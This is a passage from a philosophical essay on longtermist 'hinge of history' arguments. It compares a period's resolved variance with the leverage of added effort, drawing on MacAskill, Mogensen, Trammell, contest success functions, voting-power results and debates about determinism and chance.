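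A changing scale factor alters the plan. If influentialness falls by 2 per cent a year, this has the same effect as adding 2 percentage points to δ, and the donor in the first example should spend 3 per cent a year instead of 1. A steady rise has the same effect as lowering δ, so the donor should spend more slowly.

MacAskill includes the annual risk of extinction or lock-in in δ, because it is the chance that money saved for later will come too late to improve anything. An opportunity to *reduce* that risk belongs in the scale factor. A large extinction risk that nobody can reduce therefore gives donors a reason to spend sooner, but it doesn't make the century more influential.

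The scale factor also depends on what other people are funding. When the interview with Trammell came out in March 2020, he thought the COVID-19 pandemic was probably not the time for patient donors to spend, even though it looked like an obvious one. He expected most of the damage to come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors are happy to spend on such crises. He advised patient donors to wait until they were richer or until there was a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

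Opportunities that pay off only in the distant future may be cheap for the opposite reason. In the interview, Trammell estimated that a hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90 per cent as much as buying it outright, so a patient buyer can get the land from the hundredth year onwards for the remaining 10 per cent. In the 2019 post, MacAskill imagined an auction of other solar systems. If settling them paid off only after a very long time, and most bidders cared little about such distant benefits, longtermists could buy enormous influence at a low price. He compares this with the Louisiana Purchase, in which the United States paid $15 million for land that now makes up 23.3 per cent of its territory.

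### Cases that separate leverage from pivotality

MacAskill's hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole human future without being able to know it. Suppose, for example, that a band must settle in one of two valleys. One leads eventually to a V of 100 and the other to 0, and nobody can tell which is which. The choice settles a variance of 2,500, more than the entire three-period model contains. But an extra basket of grain would leave the odds at one half, so the moment's influentialness is zero. If anyone knew which valley was better, telling the band would raise the expected V by 50.

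The 2019 post has a less fanciful version. Hunter-gatherers could each have contributed more to technological progress than people can now, but they could not have known that innovation would benefit the distant future. Nobody before the 17th century had the concept of expected value. MacAskill lists several periods that may have been hinges, including the age when the major world religions formed, and judges that in almost every case the people of the time knew too little to take advantage of it. He thinks some of the American founders may be an exception. John Adams wrote that the institutions they were making would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they began wrongly they would return to the right path only by accident.

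In the opposite case, the leverage is large but little is unsettled. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but didn't. This person still counts as highly influential, because influentialness measures what people can do rather than what they do.

Resolved variance can give the opposite verdict. Suppose that speaking to Hitler would have raised V by 100, but the person had only a one in a thousand chance of speaking. The decision then settles a variance of about 10. With an even chance of speaking, it would settle 2,500, although the person could achieve the same amount in both cases. The van driver who could have stolen the bank's money, from the previous section, is in a similar position. MacAskill's example does depend on the person's foreknowledge, since an ordinary acquaintance of Hitler's in 1910 knew no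 more about what was at stake than the hunter-gatherer did.

The two examples seem to conflict. If influentialness is about what people *can* do, the hunter-gatherer's ignorance shouldn't matter, because he or she could have chosen the right valley. Mogensen raises this difficulty about past people in general and describes a solution, which is to measure how much good people would have done if they had tried to do the most good through direct spending. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have tried, and our own to judge how much good it would have done. The hunter-gatherer would then have had to guess, while the person in 1910 would have known what to say.

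MacAskill's comparison between the 17th and 20th centuries depends on population. The 20th century had five times as many people, so if each century's influence were divided equally among its inhabitants, the 20th would need more than five times as much in total for each person to have more influence than a person in the 17th. A historian could therefore call the 20th century more pivotal while a donor able to send money to either century chose the 17th, without either being mistaken. Equal division is a simplifying assumption, though, and the donor would also have to consider how little the 17th-century recipients knew.

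### Separating spending from investment

Mogensen's deeper objection is that nobody can apply the definition without knowing what counts as direct spending. MacAskill says that investment includes financial saving and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists. Mogensen asks whether it also includes money spent recruiting altruists and time spent giving existing altruists more influence. Both seem to belong in the same category as time spent recruiting, but MacAskill mentions neither.

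MacAskill also allows that someone in 1600 might have had a good direct opportunity to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. This isn't strictly inconsistent with treating recruitment as investment. Mogensen points out that one can persuade people that courts should stop using torture without turning anyone into an impartial altruist. But he sees no obvious reason to treat these two ways of changing people's minds differently.

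Longtermists can't use the natural definition, on which spending pays off soon and investment pays off much later. They believe that nearly all the value of what they do lies in the far future, so everything they consider worth doing would be an investment. Opportunities to shape the far future would then add nothing to a time's influentialness, which is the opposite of what MacAskill intends. Longtermists would also have to favour investment by definition, whereas MacAskill thinks evidence about the present could overturn the case for it.

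The best available repair is to distinguish investment from direct spending by who makes the next decision, instead of by when the benefits arrive. The idea comes from MacAskill's 2019 post, where he calls saving and movement-building "buck-passing" strategies because they put resources in the hands of future decision-makers whose judgement one trusts. On this view, an act is an investment to the extent that it works through what those decision-makers later decide to do, and direct spending to the extent that it improves the future in any other way.

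This handles Mogensen's examples fairly well. Recruiting altruists is an investment, whether one spends time or money on it, and so is increasing their influence. Ending judicial torture is direct spending, even if the benefits last a million years. Preventing extinction is almost entirely direct spending, because although it keeps one's successors alive to make decisions, nearly all the value it protects comes from everybody else.

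Some acts remain mixed. The founder of a religion may change the values of a whole society and also leave a wealthy organisation to trusted heirs. To calculate the founder's influentialness, we would have to separate these effects, but the organisation's later decisions may have made the new values last. The repaired definition specifies what to estimate here, but the estimate could be very rough.

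### Leverage in the three-period model

The model still needs figures for what effort can achieve, and these are as arbitrary as the rest of it. Suppose that one unit of effort does nothing in period 1, because nobody can deflect the natural hazard. In period 2, a unit raises the chance of a good settlement from 50 to 51 per cent. In period 3, it raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points after either settlement.

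A period's leverage is the change in probability multiplied by the stakes. A good settlement is worth 60 more than a bad one, so a unit in period 2 is worth 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. Success is worth 100 more than failure, so a unit in period 3 is worth 0.002 × 100 = 0.2.

| Period | Share of total variance | Stakes once reached | Effect of one unit on the odds | Leverage once reached | Leverage seen from the start |
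|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 60 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 60 | 1 point | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 48% | 100 | 0.2 points | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The last column multiplies by 0.8, the chance that the civilisation survives to use the effort. MacAskill includes that chance in the discount rate, so influentialness corresponds to the figures before this multiplication, which assume the civilisation survives.

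Period 2 has the most leverage, three times that of period 3, although period 3 settles more of the variance and has higher stakes. Period 1 settles almost a quarter of the variance but has no leverage. This order depends on the assumed effects of effort. If a unit of effort in period 3 raised the chance of success by 0.6 points, the two later periods would have equal leverage. If the civilisation learned to build shelters that raised the chance of surviving the hazard by 1 point per unit of effort, period 1 would also have a leverage of 0.6, and its share of the variance would hardly change.

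People in period 1 can still do some good by saving. Suppose that an invested unit grows by a factor of g from each period to the next, provided the civilisation survives. Judged from period 1, a unit saved then and spent in period 2 is worth 0.48 × g. In period 2, a unit is worth 0.6 if spent and 0.2 × g if saved for period 3. If g is more than 3, people in period 2 should therefore save, even though theirs is the most influential period.

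Mogensen found another, related ambiguity. Influentialness could mean the good that direct spending achieves, or how far that good exceeds what investing would achieve. MacAskill's comparisons with the past seem to use the first meaning. Mogensen objects that this meaning can mislead someone choosing between spending and investing. If the value of investing had risen throughout history exactly as fast as the value of spending, a rising trend in influentialness in this sense would be no reason to save.

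Ranking periods by the excess isn't reliable either. If g is 2.5, spending in period 2 is worth 0.6 and saving is worth 0.5, an excess of 0.1. In period 3 there is nothing later to save for, so the excess is the full 0.2. Period 3 now ranks first, yet people in period 2 should still spend. Their decision depends on whether the excess in their own period is positive.

All these figures are for one additional unit. At a constant 1 point per unit, fifty units would make a good settlement certain and any more would achieve nothing, so a fund that had grown 17,000-fold couldn't do 17,000 times as much good. Diminishing returns also make it wrong to spend everything in the most influential period. If each doubling of spending did the same amount of good, and the scale factors of periods 2 and 3 were 0.6 and 0.2, a donor in period 1 should set aside three-quarters of the fund for period 2 and a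 quarter for period 3, whatever the rate of return.

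## When settling much and offering leverage come apart

In the three-period model, period 3 settles the most variance, but period 2 offers the most leverage. Writing out both measures for a single period shows why they rank the periods differently and what would make the rankings match.

### The two formulas

Suppose a period has two possible results. The good one has probability p, and D is the stakes, the gap in expected V between the two. Before the period, the current expectation lies (1 − p)D below the good result and pD above the bad one. A good result therefore raises it by (1 − p)D, and a bad result lowers it by pD. Squaring each change and weighting it by its probability gives

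Resolved variance = p × (1 − p)²D² + (1 − p) × p²D² = p(1 − p)D².

For people who have reached the settlement in the model, p is 0.5 and D is 60, so the formula gives 900, as before.

Leverage, as before, is the stakes multiplied by what effort does to the odds:

Leverage = D × (change in p per unit of effort).

The formulas have one term in common, D, and only the variance formula squares it. A period with ten times the stakes of an otherwise identical one therefore has a hundred times the variance but ten times the leverage.

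Periods with nearly equal variance can also have very different stakes. A period with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 100 has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, and one with an even chance of gaining 20 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 20² = 100. On the variance view, the two periods are almost equally pivotal. But raising the chance of the gain by one percentage point is worth 1 in the first period and 0.2 in the second.

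That isn't enough reason for a donor to prefer the first period, because a percentage point may cost more there. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent doubles it, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent increases it by only a fiftieth.

Variance also does not measure how much room is left for improvement. If the chance of gaining 100 is 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the variance is still 99 and each added percentage point is still worth 1. But only one point is left to add, so effort could gain at most 1, compared with 99 in principle when the chance is 1 per cent.

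### Four cases

A period can have variance, leverage, both or neither. In the examples below, the stakes are always 60.

| Case | Chance of the good result | Effect of one unit of effort | Resolved variance | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural hazard nobody can avert | 0.8 | none | 576 | 0 |
| A ruler certain to choose well, whom someone could sway | 1 | 1 point down | 0 | 0.6, but only for doing harm |
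| An open contest | 0.5 | 1 point up | 900 | 0.6 |
| A settled routine | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

The natural hazard is period 1 of the model. MacAskill's historical equivalent is 1600, when people didn't know about most of the existential risks they faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about them anyway.

Suppose a king is certain to sign a peace treaty because nobody intends to argue against it, although he would listen to an old general who did. The probability of peace is already 1, so effort can only lower it, which gives leverage to someone who wants a war. If the king is instead certain to choose war because nobody will speak for peace, an altruist has leverage even though the variance is zero. Speaking up is worth 0.6 if it would give peace a 1 per cent chance. MacAskill's example of the person who could have discouraged Hitler in 1910 has this form,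 provided it was certain that the person would stay silent.

In the open contest, the result is uncertain and effort can change it. An example of a settled routine is a parliament that renews the same law every year whatever anyone says. A period also scores zero on both measures if nothing is at stake (D = 0), no matter how uncertain the result is or how easily people could change it.

### Nature and decisions

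Counting only the variance that comes from people's decisions would bring the measures closer together. Suppose negotiators reach the settlement in period 2 after a harvest that is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance of a good settlement is 80 per cent after a good harvest and 20 per cent after a bad one.

The harvest moves the current expectation from 60 to either 78 or 42, a change of 18 either way, so nature accounts for 18² = 324 of the variance. The negotiators then settle 0.8 × 0.2 × 60² = 576, whichever way the harvest went. Together these make up the total variance of 900, of which decisions account for 64 per cent.

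This would remove the natural hazard from the list of pivotal periods. But the 576 measures how uncertain the negotiators' choice is, not how much one altruist could change it. An altruist with no access to the negotiators has no more influence over their choice than over the weather.

Even the people who make a decision may each have very little control over it. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter, such as New Mexico and Virginia. If an election like this determined the settlement in the model, voters' decisions would account for the entire variance of 900, but an average vote would be worth only about 60 / 60,000,000, or a millionth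 of a unit of V. If a king who was equally likely to choose either settlement decided instead, his choice would also account for all 900, but it would change V by 60.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) applies *Poincaré's inequality* to voting, where it connects the variance of the outcome to the power of the voters. Suppose everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, and call a voter's influence the chance that changing that one vote would change the outcome. The inequality implies that the voters' influences add up to at least 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two results. This is the variance of the outcome if one result counts as +1 and the other as −1. If both results are equally likely, the total influence must therefore be at least 1, but the inequality doesn't determine how it is divided among the voters. If one voter is a dictator, that voter has an influence of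 1 and everyone else has none. In a majority vote among a million people, each has an influence of about 1 in 1,250, for a total of about 800.

Real voters don't choose at random, and most have less power than the coin-toss model implies. In that model, the chance of casting a decisive vote is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on American and European elections and found instead that the chance is roughly proportional to 1/n, so it falls much faster as the electorate grows.

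Having little control doesn't necessarily mean having little leverage, however, because more may be at stake in a larger election. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, quotes Toby Ord's summary of a relevant proof. A commenter on the post explains that if the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, the chance of casting a decisive vote is at least 1/n multiplied by twice the underdog's chance of winning. In an even race, the minimum is 1/n. The total benefit to all citizens grows with n, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of being decisive. Ord concludes that voting does more good than harm roughly when the better candidate's value to the average citizen exceeds the burden of voting.

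The bound is small for voters when the result is predictable. If the underdog has a 5 per cent chance of winning, the bound falls to a tenth of 1/n. At most about 20 million people vote in California, so 1/n is at least about 1 in 20 million there, but Gelman puts the chance of a tie far below that.

People can sometimes change the part of the variance that comes from nature. Suppose an altruist builds a granary that raises the chance of a good settlement after a bad harvest from 20 to 30 per cent. The overall chance rises from 50 to 55 per cent, which is worth 0.05 × 60 = 3. The total variance hardly changes, falling from 900 to 891, but the share that comes from decisions rises from 64 to 75 per cent. The altruist achieved this by making the harvest matter less, without influencing the negotiators.

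### A contest that links the measures

Economists use *contest success functions* to turn the efforts of rivals into their chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, lists wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings among the conflicts they could describe. The simplest version is

p = x / (x + y),

where x is the effort on the good side and y is the effort on the other. It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a research race that fits it exactly. Each firm pays for a number of experiments, every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, and the firm with the best idea wins. A firm that runs 30 of the 100 experiments has a 30 per cent chance.

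To find the leverage, we need the rate at which p rises as x increases. Calculus gives y / (x + y)², which we can rearrange as

[x / (x + y)] × [y / (x + y)] / x = p(1 − p) / x.

Multiplying by the stakes gives D × p(1 − p) / x. Since the resolved variance is p(1 − p)D²,

Leverage = resolved variance / (D × x).

In the model, if each side puts 25 units into the settlement, the leverage is 900 / (60 × 25) = 0.6, the figure assumed for period 2 in the previous section.

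So if two periods have the same stakes and the same effort on the good side, the one that settles more variance also offers more leverage. But that effort is rarely the same. In the table below, the stakes are 100 and the other side always puts in 100 units of effort.

| Effort on the good side (x) | Chance of the good result | Resolved variance | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98 | 0.98 |
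| 25 | 20% | 1,600 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 50% | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 80% | 1,600 | 0.04 |

As the good side grows from 1 unit to 100, the variance increases about 25-fold while the leverage falls to about a quarter of its initial value. The contest is most pivotal when the sides are equal, but a donor achieves most by being among the first to help.

People's effort also depends on what they think is at stake. Suppose each side values victory at W units of effort and keeps adding effort until another unit would raise its expected gain by less than one unit. Both sides stop at W/4. Someone outside the contest who values the result at D then has a leverage of D × 0.25 / (W/4) = D/W. If the contestants care about everything the outsider cares about, D equals W, and raising the stakes from 100 to 10,000 leaves the leverage at 1 but makes the variance 10,000 times as large.

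On these assumptions, a donor should look for contests where the parties overlook most of what is at stake. If they are fighting over a border and ignoring the effect on the next thousand years, D/W could be very large. For a similar reason, Trammell advises patient donors to avoid crises that already attract other funders.

### When the link fails

The formula for p assumes that each unit of effort is one more ticket in a fair draw. We can see what happens without that assumption by looking at the odds, which are p / (1 − p). In the raffle the odds are x/y, so one more unit raises them by a proportion of 1/x. More generally, if a unit of effort raises the odds by a small proportion q, it raises p by about p(1 − p)q, and

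Leverage = q × resolved variance / D.

The link between the measures therefore depends on q, and q need not be 1/x.

Luck may matter more in a contest than it does in a raffle. In a common version of the formula, contestants' chances are proportional to their efforts raised to a power m, which makes q equal to m/x. Jia and colleagues explain that a low m describes a "noisy" contest, and that as m approaches zero the result becomes a lottery that effort can't affect. With m at 0.01 and 25 units on each side, the settlement still has a variance of 900, but its leverage is only 0.006. A contest that looks evenly fought can therefore be nearly as hard to influence as a natural hazard.

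Contestants may also have a chance of winning before they make any effort. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives each side a fixed number of tickets as a headstart. If the good side's headstart is b, q falls to 1/(b + x). If each side starts with 1,000 tickets and adds 25, the odds are still even, but the leverage falls from 0.6 to about 0.015. Critics have called such headstarts ad hoc. Yu responds by deriving them from general conditions. One condition compares how much two rivals' efforts reduce each other's chances, relative to making no effort. The ratio of these reductions must stay the same when everyone's effort grows in the same proportion. This condition applies only to what effort adds, so it allows a headstart.

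Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio formula is that it rules out peace and surrender. If neither side made any effort, either could raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty with the smallest effort, so both would be tempted to fight. If only one side made an effort, it could cut that effort almost to nothing and still be certain to win, and the other side would then have reason to fight back. He also points out that, under the formula, a side making no effort loses everything, however little its opponent does, whereas in a real war the victor would have to spend resources to find and seize everything of value. The link between variance and leverage also breaks down at x = 0, as with the king who is certain to choose war because nobody has spoken for peace. The variance is zero, and dividing it by D × x gives 0/0, yet the first unit of effort against an opponent's 100 raises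 the chance of success from nothing to almost 1 per cent.

He proposes an alternative in which the chances depend on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

Under the difference formula, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, so peace and surrender are both possible. Each unit of effort raises the odds by the same proportion, about k, however much effort came before. Leverage is then k × resolved variance / D, so for given stakes the two measures rise and fall together and both peak when the sides are equal. Hirshleifer thinks this formula fits war better than the ratio formula does, since going from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger brings an enormous gain. He reserves the ratio formula for near-ideal battles, with open ground, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference formula suits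 conflicts in which the losers can hide and the winners tire.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives both formulas from general conditions, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the particular conflict. If one side has 10 units and the other has 20, the ratio formula gives them the same chances as 100 against 200, while the difference formula gives them the same chances as 110 against 120. A historian who doesn't know which comparison is closer to the truth can't work out one side's leverage from the variance.

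Both formulas, as used here, also assume that the opponent doesn't respond. If the opponent in an even contest matches each extra unit, p stays at one half, so the variance is still 900 but the leverage is zero.

### Explaining and advising

A defender of leverage can say that variance is a bad guide to action because it directs attention to hazards nobody can avert and away from rulers whom nobody has tried to persuade. MacAskill similarly remarks that a high but irreducible risk of extinction would be only "of historical interest".

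But irreducible uncertainty can affect what people should do, even if they shouldn't try to change it. Suppose a settlement is equally likely to be good or bad, and a project gains 3 after a good one and loses 2 after a bad one. Starting the project before the settlement gains 0.5 on average. Waiting, and starting only if the settlement is good, gains 1.5 on average. Someone who can't influence the settlement still benefits from knowing that a lot depends on it and when it will happen. MacAskill's remark is right about where to direct effort, but too strong if it means that such a period has no practical importance.

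Leverage is a poor guide to where the outcome was settled. Suppose two alliances each put a million people into an evenly matched war with stakes of 60. If the raffle formula applies, one more soldier has a leverage of 0.000015. Ranked by leverage, this war would fall below a village dispute with stakes of 1 whose odds one more person could shift by one percentage point. But if the dispute was also evenly balanced, the war settled 3,600 times as much variance.

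Parfit draws on both ideas in *On What Matters*. His word "decisive" concerns how much the coming centuries will settle, and his condition "if we act wisely" concerns what people can change. But his "we" seems to mean humanity as a whole, while leverage measures only what one more unit of effort can achieve. If people acting together could guarantee a good settlement in the model, they would gain (1 − p)D = 30, even if that settlement depended on a war between millions in which hardly anyone could make a difference alone.

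## Whether the uncertainty lies in the world or in our knowledge

Someone tosses a fair coin on Monday, covers it without looking and uncovers it on Friday. If heads pays 10 and tails pays nothing, the payoff has a variance of 25. That variance disappears on Monday, when the coin lands, if we calculate it from the state of the coin, but only on Friday, when people see the result, if we calculate it from what they know. A variance is relative to some set of probabilities, so anyone who calls a period pivotal has to say which probabilities they mean. The question has not arisen so far in the three-period model because everyone in it learns what a period settled as soon as the period ends.

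The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a coin toss he performs for audiences in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. Before the toss, people readily say the probability of heads is one half. After he has tossed the coin, peeked at it and covered it, most of them hesitate to say so again, because the result is now fixed and they just don't know it. He sometimes uses a two-headed coin, so the result was certain even before the toss, and the audience's first answer depended on trusting him.

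### Settling and revealing

Suppose the hazard in period 1 is an asteroid, and astronomers work out its course a century before it is due. Their discovery moves the current expectation from 48 to either 0 or 60, so the 576 units of variance previously assigned to period 1 are now assigned to the date of the discovery. But the discovery didn't change the asteroid's course. If a collision put it on that course a million years earlier, the collision determined the outcome, whether or not anyone ever observed the asteroid.

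A less reliable survey would resolve only part of the variance of 576. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of finding a suspicious object, which would then have a 50 per cent chance of striking, and that finding nothing rules out a strike. The expectation falls from 48 to 30 if the survey finds an object and rises to 60 if it doesn't. The survey therefore resolves 0.4 × 18² + 0.6 × 12² = 216, and period 1 resolves the other 360.

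To define the two versions, let Hₜ be the complete history of the world up to the end of period t, and let Iₜ be everything that a particular observer knows at that time. E(V | Hₜ) is the expectation of V given that history. Then:

Variance settled in period t = average of [E(V | Hₜ) − E(V | Hₜ₋₁)]²

Variance revealed in period t = average of [E(V | Iₜ) − E(V | Iₜ₋₁)]²

The earlier proof that the periods' scores add up works for both, as long as the observer forgets nothing. If a fire destroyed all record and memory of the astronomers' forecast, the expectation would return to 48 and then move again in period 1. It would have changed by the same amount three times, for a total of 1,728. The observer also has to be imaginary, since extinction would leave nobody to learn that it had happened.

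If both calculations start from the same probabilities and the observer knows only about things that have already happened, the total revealed by any date can't exceed the total settled by then. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, mentions as an exception a person who gets "crystal ball" information about an unsettled future, perhaps through a wormhole. Everyone else learns of events after they happen, as in Eagle's example of someone who arrives late at a meeting and finds that the others have already voted.

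*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) gives a test for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If a probability between 0 and 1 would become 0 or 1 once you knew the whole of history up to now, it expressed only ignorance. For example, halfway through a recording of an old football match, you might give your team a two-thirds chance of winning, but the result is already in the record books. Complete knowledge of football history would still leave the result of tomorrow's match open, so some of that uncertainty lies in the world.

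### The determinism objection

The test causes trouble if the world is deterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this means that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Complete knowledge of the past would then make every probability 0 or 1, including those for tomorrow's match. In the model, the initial state would determine all 2,496 units, and the hazard, the settlement and the final draw would only reveal what was already determined.

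Demarest (2016), in *The Universe Had One Chance*, accepts something close to this. She argues that in a deterministic world all useful probabilities derive from one initial chance event, the only genuine one. On the variance view, that event would be the hinge of history. McCoy (2018), in *The Universe Never Had a Chance*, replies that we have no evidence of such an event. McCoy also points out that a universe that began with a big bang has a finite age but no first moment, just as there is no first positive number. Even without a first moment, later periods would not be pivotal on the variance view, because determinism implies that the state of the world at any date, however early, had already settled everything that followed.

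In *Strong Determinism*, Chen discusses a stronger form of determinism, in which only one history of the universe is possible. Even the initial variance of V would then be zero, so a period's share of that variance would be 0/0, which is undefined.

The objection relies on counting in order of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in most deterministic physical theories later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. A complete description of the world in period 3 would therefore be as informative about V as a complete description of the world's beginning. If we applied the Shapley rule to three such descriptions, one for each period, each would get 832, a third of the total. The first moment would no longer be privileged, but every moment would get the same share whatever happened in it, so this method can't identify a hinge either.

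### Irreducible chance

The most direct reply is that determinism is false. Many physicists believe quantum mechanics has shown this, because it gives only a probability that a radium atom will decay in a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that belief partly mistaken. The theory's basic equation is deterministic, and chance enters only if something interrupts the process it describes, which some interpretations assume and others deny. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm produced a fully deterministic version of the theory that makes the same predictions as the standard one, although nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to all of particle physics.

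Ordinary observation may not decide the question either. A ball on a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle obeys deterministic laws, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies tiny differences in its path. Someone who checked every 30 seconds and noted only which quarter of the table the ball was in would get a list that looked random.

Even if irreducible chance exists, chance events may not occur at the times historians consider pivotal. The encyclopedia describes a world that is deterministic except that particles appear spontaneously once every thousand years. If this happened in 1500 and will next happen in 2500, then on a strict reading of settled variance, neither world war settled anything, because the event in 1500 had already determined how both would go. The real world may contain vastly more chance events, but the date on which a war became inevitable would still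 depend on how fast microscopic chance events grow to have large effects. Irreducible chance therefore answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't give historians dates they could ever work out.

### Chance in coarse descriptions

Historians describe the world in terms of armies, laws and harvests. Described that way, it can have several possible futures even if its particles have only one. List and Pivato show how with a simple example. The state of a system is a number between 0 and 1, and each state determines the next: a number up to one half doubles, and a larger number s becomes 2 − 2s. Starting from 1/7, the system goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, back to 2/7, and so on.

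A coarse description might record only A for a number up to one half and B for a larger one. The history that starts from 1/7 then becomes A, A, B, B, A, B. Every sequence of letters is possible, and the starting numbers that produce any given run of letters are split evenly by length between those that give A next and those that give B. The natural probabilities are therefore those of a fair coin, and no list of past letters, however long, would let anyone predict the next one.

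If V is 100 when the third letter is B and 0 otherwise, its variance is 2,500. Knowing the exact number at step 1 resolves all of that variance. In the coarse description, the first two letters resolve none of it and the third resolves all of it, so a later step can be pivotal even in a deterministic process.

However, there are many coarse descriptions, and a finer one puts the hinge earlier. List and Pivato also divide the interval into four parts and into eight, and find that there is still chance in both cases. But with four parts, the description at each step also determines the next letter, so the third letter is settled at step 2. With eight parts, it is settled at step 1.

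The same can happen in the model if the negotiators in period 2 have privately made up their minds by the end of period 1. Period 1 scores 1,296 and period 2 scores 0 if the description includes their private convictions, but the scores are 576 and 720 if it includes only public acts. Historians with diaries for one era and only treaties for another would therefore tend to date decisions earlier in the era with the diaries, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of description for both.

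Critics suspect that coarse chances only reflect our ignorance, and Eagle agrees that talk of levels has "a rather epistemic flavour". List and Pivato respond with the example of a pair of dice. Before the throw, the chance of two ones is 1/36 in any description that mentions only dice and tables. Once the dice have landed behind a barrier, that chance is 0 or 1, but the probability for someone who can't see them is still 1/36. So we can distinguish chance from ignorance within a single level of description, even if we use that level because of our own limitations. David Kinney objects that their argument depends on a particular way of relating coarse events to fine ones, and he proposes another way under which the argument fails.

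List and Pivato's answer seems good enough for the hinge of history. A historian needs to distinguish Monday from Friday in the coin example, and the coarse description makes that possible even if philosophers eventually decide that these probabilities shouldn't be called chances.

### Probabilities relative to evidence

One could instead give up on chance and use only revealed variance. Determinism would then not be a problem, because people are ignorant of the future even if it is fixed. This approach fits Spiegelhalter's view that there are no true probabilities for our judgements to approximate, except in the quantum world and a few systems such as roulette wheels, gases and the inheritance of genes. A forecaster can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer, but has no instrument for checking a predicted 70 per cent chance of rain.

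He does accept that it can be reasonable to act as if chances existed, and cites a theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti. If your probability for a sequence of events doesn't depend on their order, you should act as if each event had the same fixed but unknown chance. The theorem is less useful for a history such as the three-period model, where order matters because a settlement can follow survival but not extinction. It might apply to a long list of similar civilisations, but we don't have such a list.

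The drawback of relying on evidence is that different observers will find different periods pivotal. If a government learns the asteroid's course and keeps it secret, the government will assign the 576 units to the discovery, while everyone else will assign them to period 1. A period can also score highly merely because people learned something in it. Parfit thought that the importance of the present depended partly on whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. If astronomers answered that question this century, the expected value of the long-run future might change enormously, but it would be odd to call the century decisive for that reason, because the answer would have been true all along.

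### Judging people in the past

Influentialness, as MacAskill defines it, is also an expectation, so it depends on whose probabilities we use, and he says they are "our own". But Mogensen points out that MacAskill's case for thinking people in 1600 had little influence rests partly on how little they knew. By our probabilities, their ignorance, like the hunter-gatherer's, didn't reduce the good they could have done.

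MacAskill gives even more weight to moral progress, which raises the same problem. He thinks educated Europeans in 1600 held moral beliefs, based on a narrow reading of Christian doctrine, that we would now deplore. But mistaken values only make people less likely to choose the best option, which is still available to them.

Mogensen credits the repair described earlier to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. In this repair, we ask what these people would have done if they had tried to do the most good according to their own beliefs, and then judge the result by our beliefs. Their beliefs include moral ones, and we can illustrate how much that matters with some invented figures.

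| Use of the money in 1600 | Expected good by their beliefs | Expected good by ours |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a heresy | 10 | −5 |
| Endowing a library | 4 | 3 |

The donor's influentialness would be 10 if we used only the donor's own beliefs, and 3, the value of the best available act, if we used only ours. With the repair it is −5, because a well-meaning donor would have suppressed the heresy. This last figure is the one you would want when deciding whether to send such a person more money.

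Influentialness covers only direct spending, so we have to imagine these people trying to do good through direct spending in particular. Mogensen notes that this is a strange aim to attribute to anyone, though he doesn't think it is necessarily a decisive objection. The figures also depend on our own moral beliefs, so people in 2400 may revise the influentialness of 1600 without learning anything new about that period.

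### Probabilities for explanation and for advice

For explaining history, the best choice is settled variance in a coarse description, with probabilities based on the best present understanding of how such events go. But a historian must leave out what happened next. We know that our ancestors survived, so if the probabilities included that knowledge, no past hazard would have had any chance of ending humanity, and every past period would score zero.

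The beliefs of people at the time can't settle how much variance a period resolved. If nobody in period 1 had heard of asteroids, they would have expected 60 throughout and given a strike zero probability. By their beliefs, the most dangerous event of their age would have had no variance to resolve. Their views can still be evidence of how open a situation was, especially when experts recorded dated probability judgements, but the historian has to decide how far to trust them.

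Advice has to use what the person acting knows or could find out in time. Telling the inhabitants of period 1 that a collision settled their fate a million years ago doesn't help them if they can't tell what the outcome was. The date of the astronomers' discovery matters more to them than the date of the collision, because they may be able to act on the discovery. Suppose that shelters would guarantee survival but lower V by 10. Without a forecast, the best plan is to build them, because expected V is 50 with shelters and 48 without. With a reliable forecast, people can build them only if the asteroid is coming, and expected V rises to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. Good advice would therefore include giving up as much as 8 of V to get the forecast.

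The discovery also changes what a later historian will have to explain. Once people know they will have both the forecast and the shelters, the asteroid's course changes the expected V by only 10, so the variance it accounts for falls from 576 to 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16.

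## Whether early or late periods settle more

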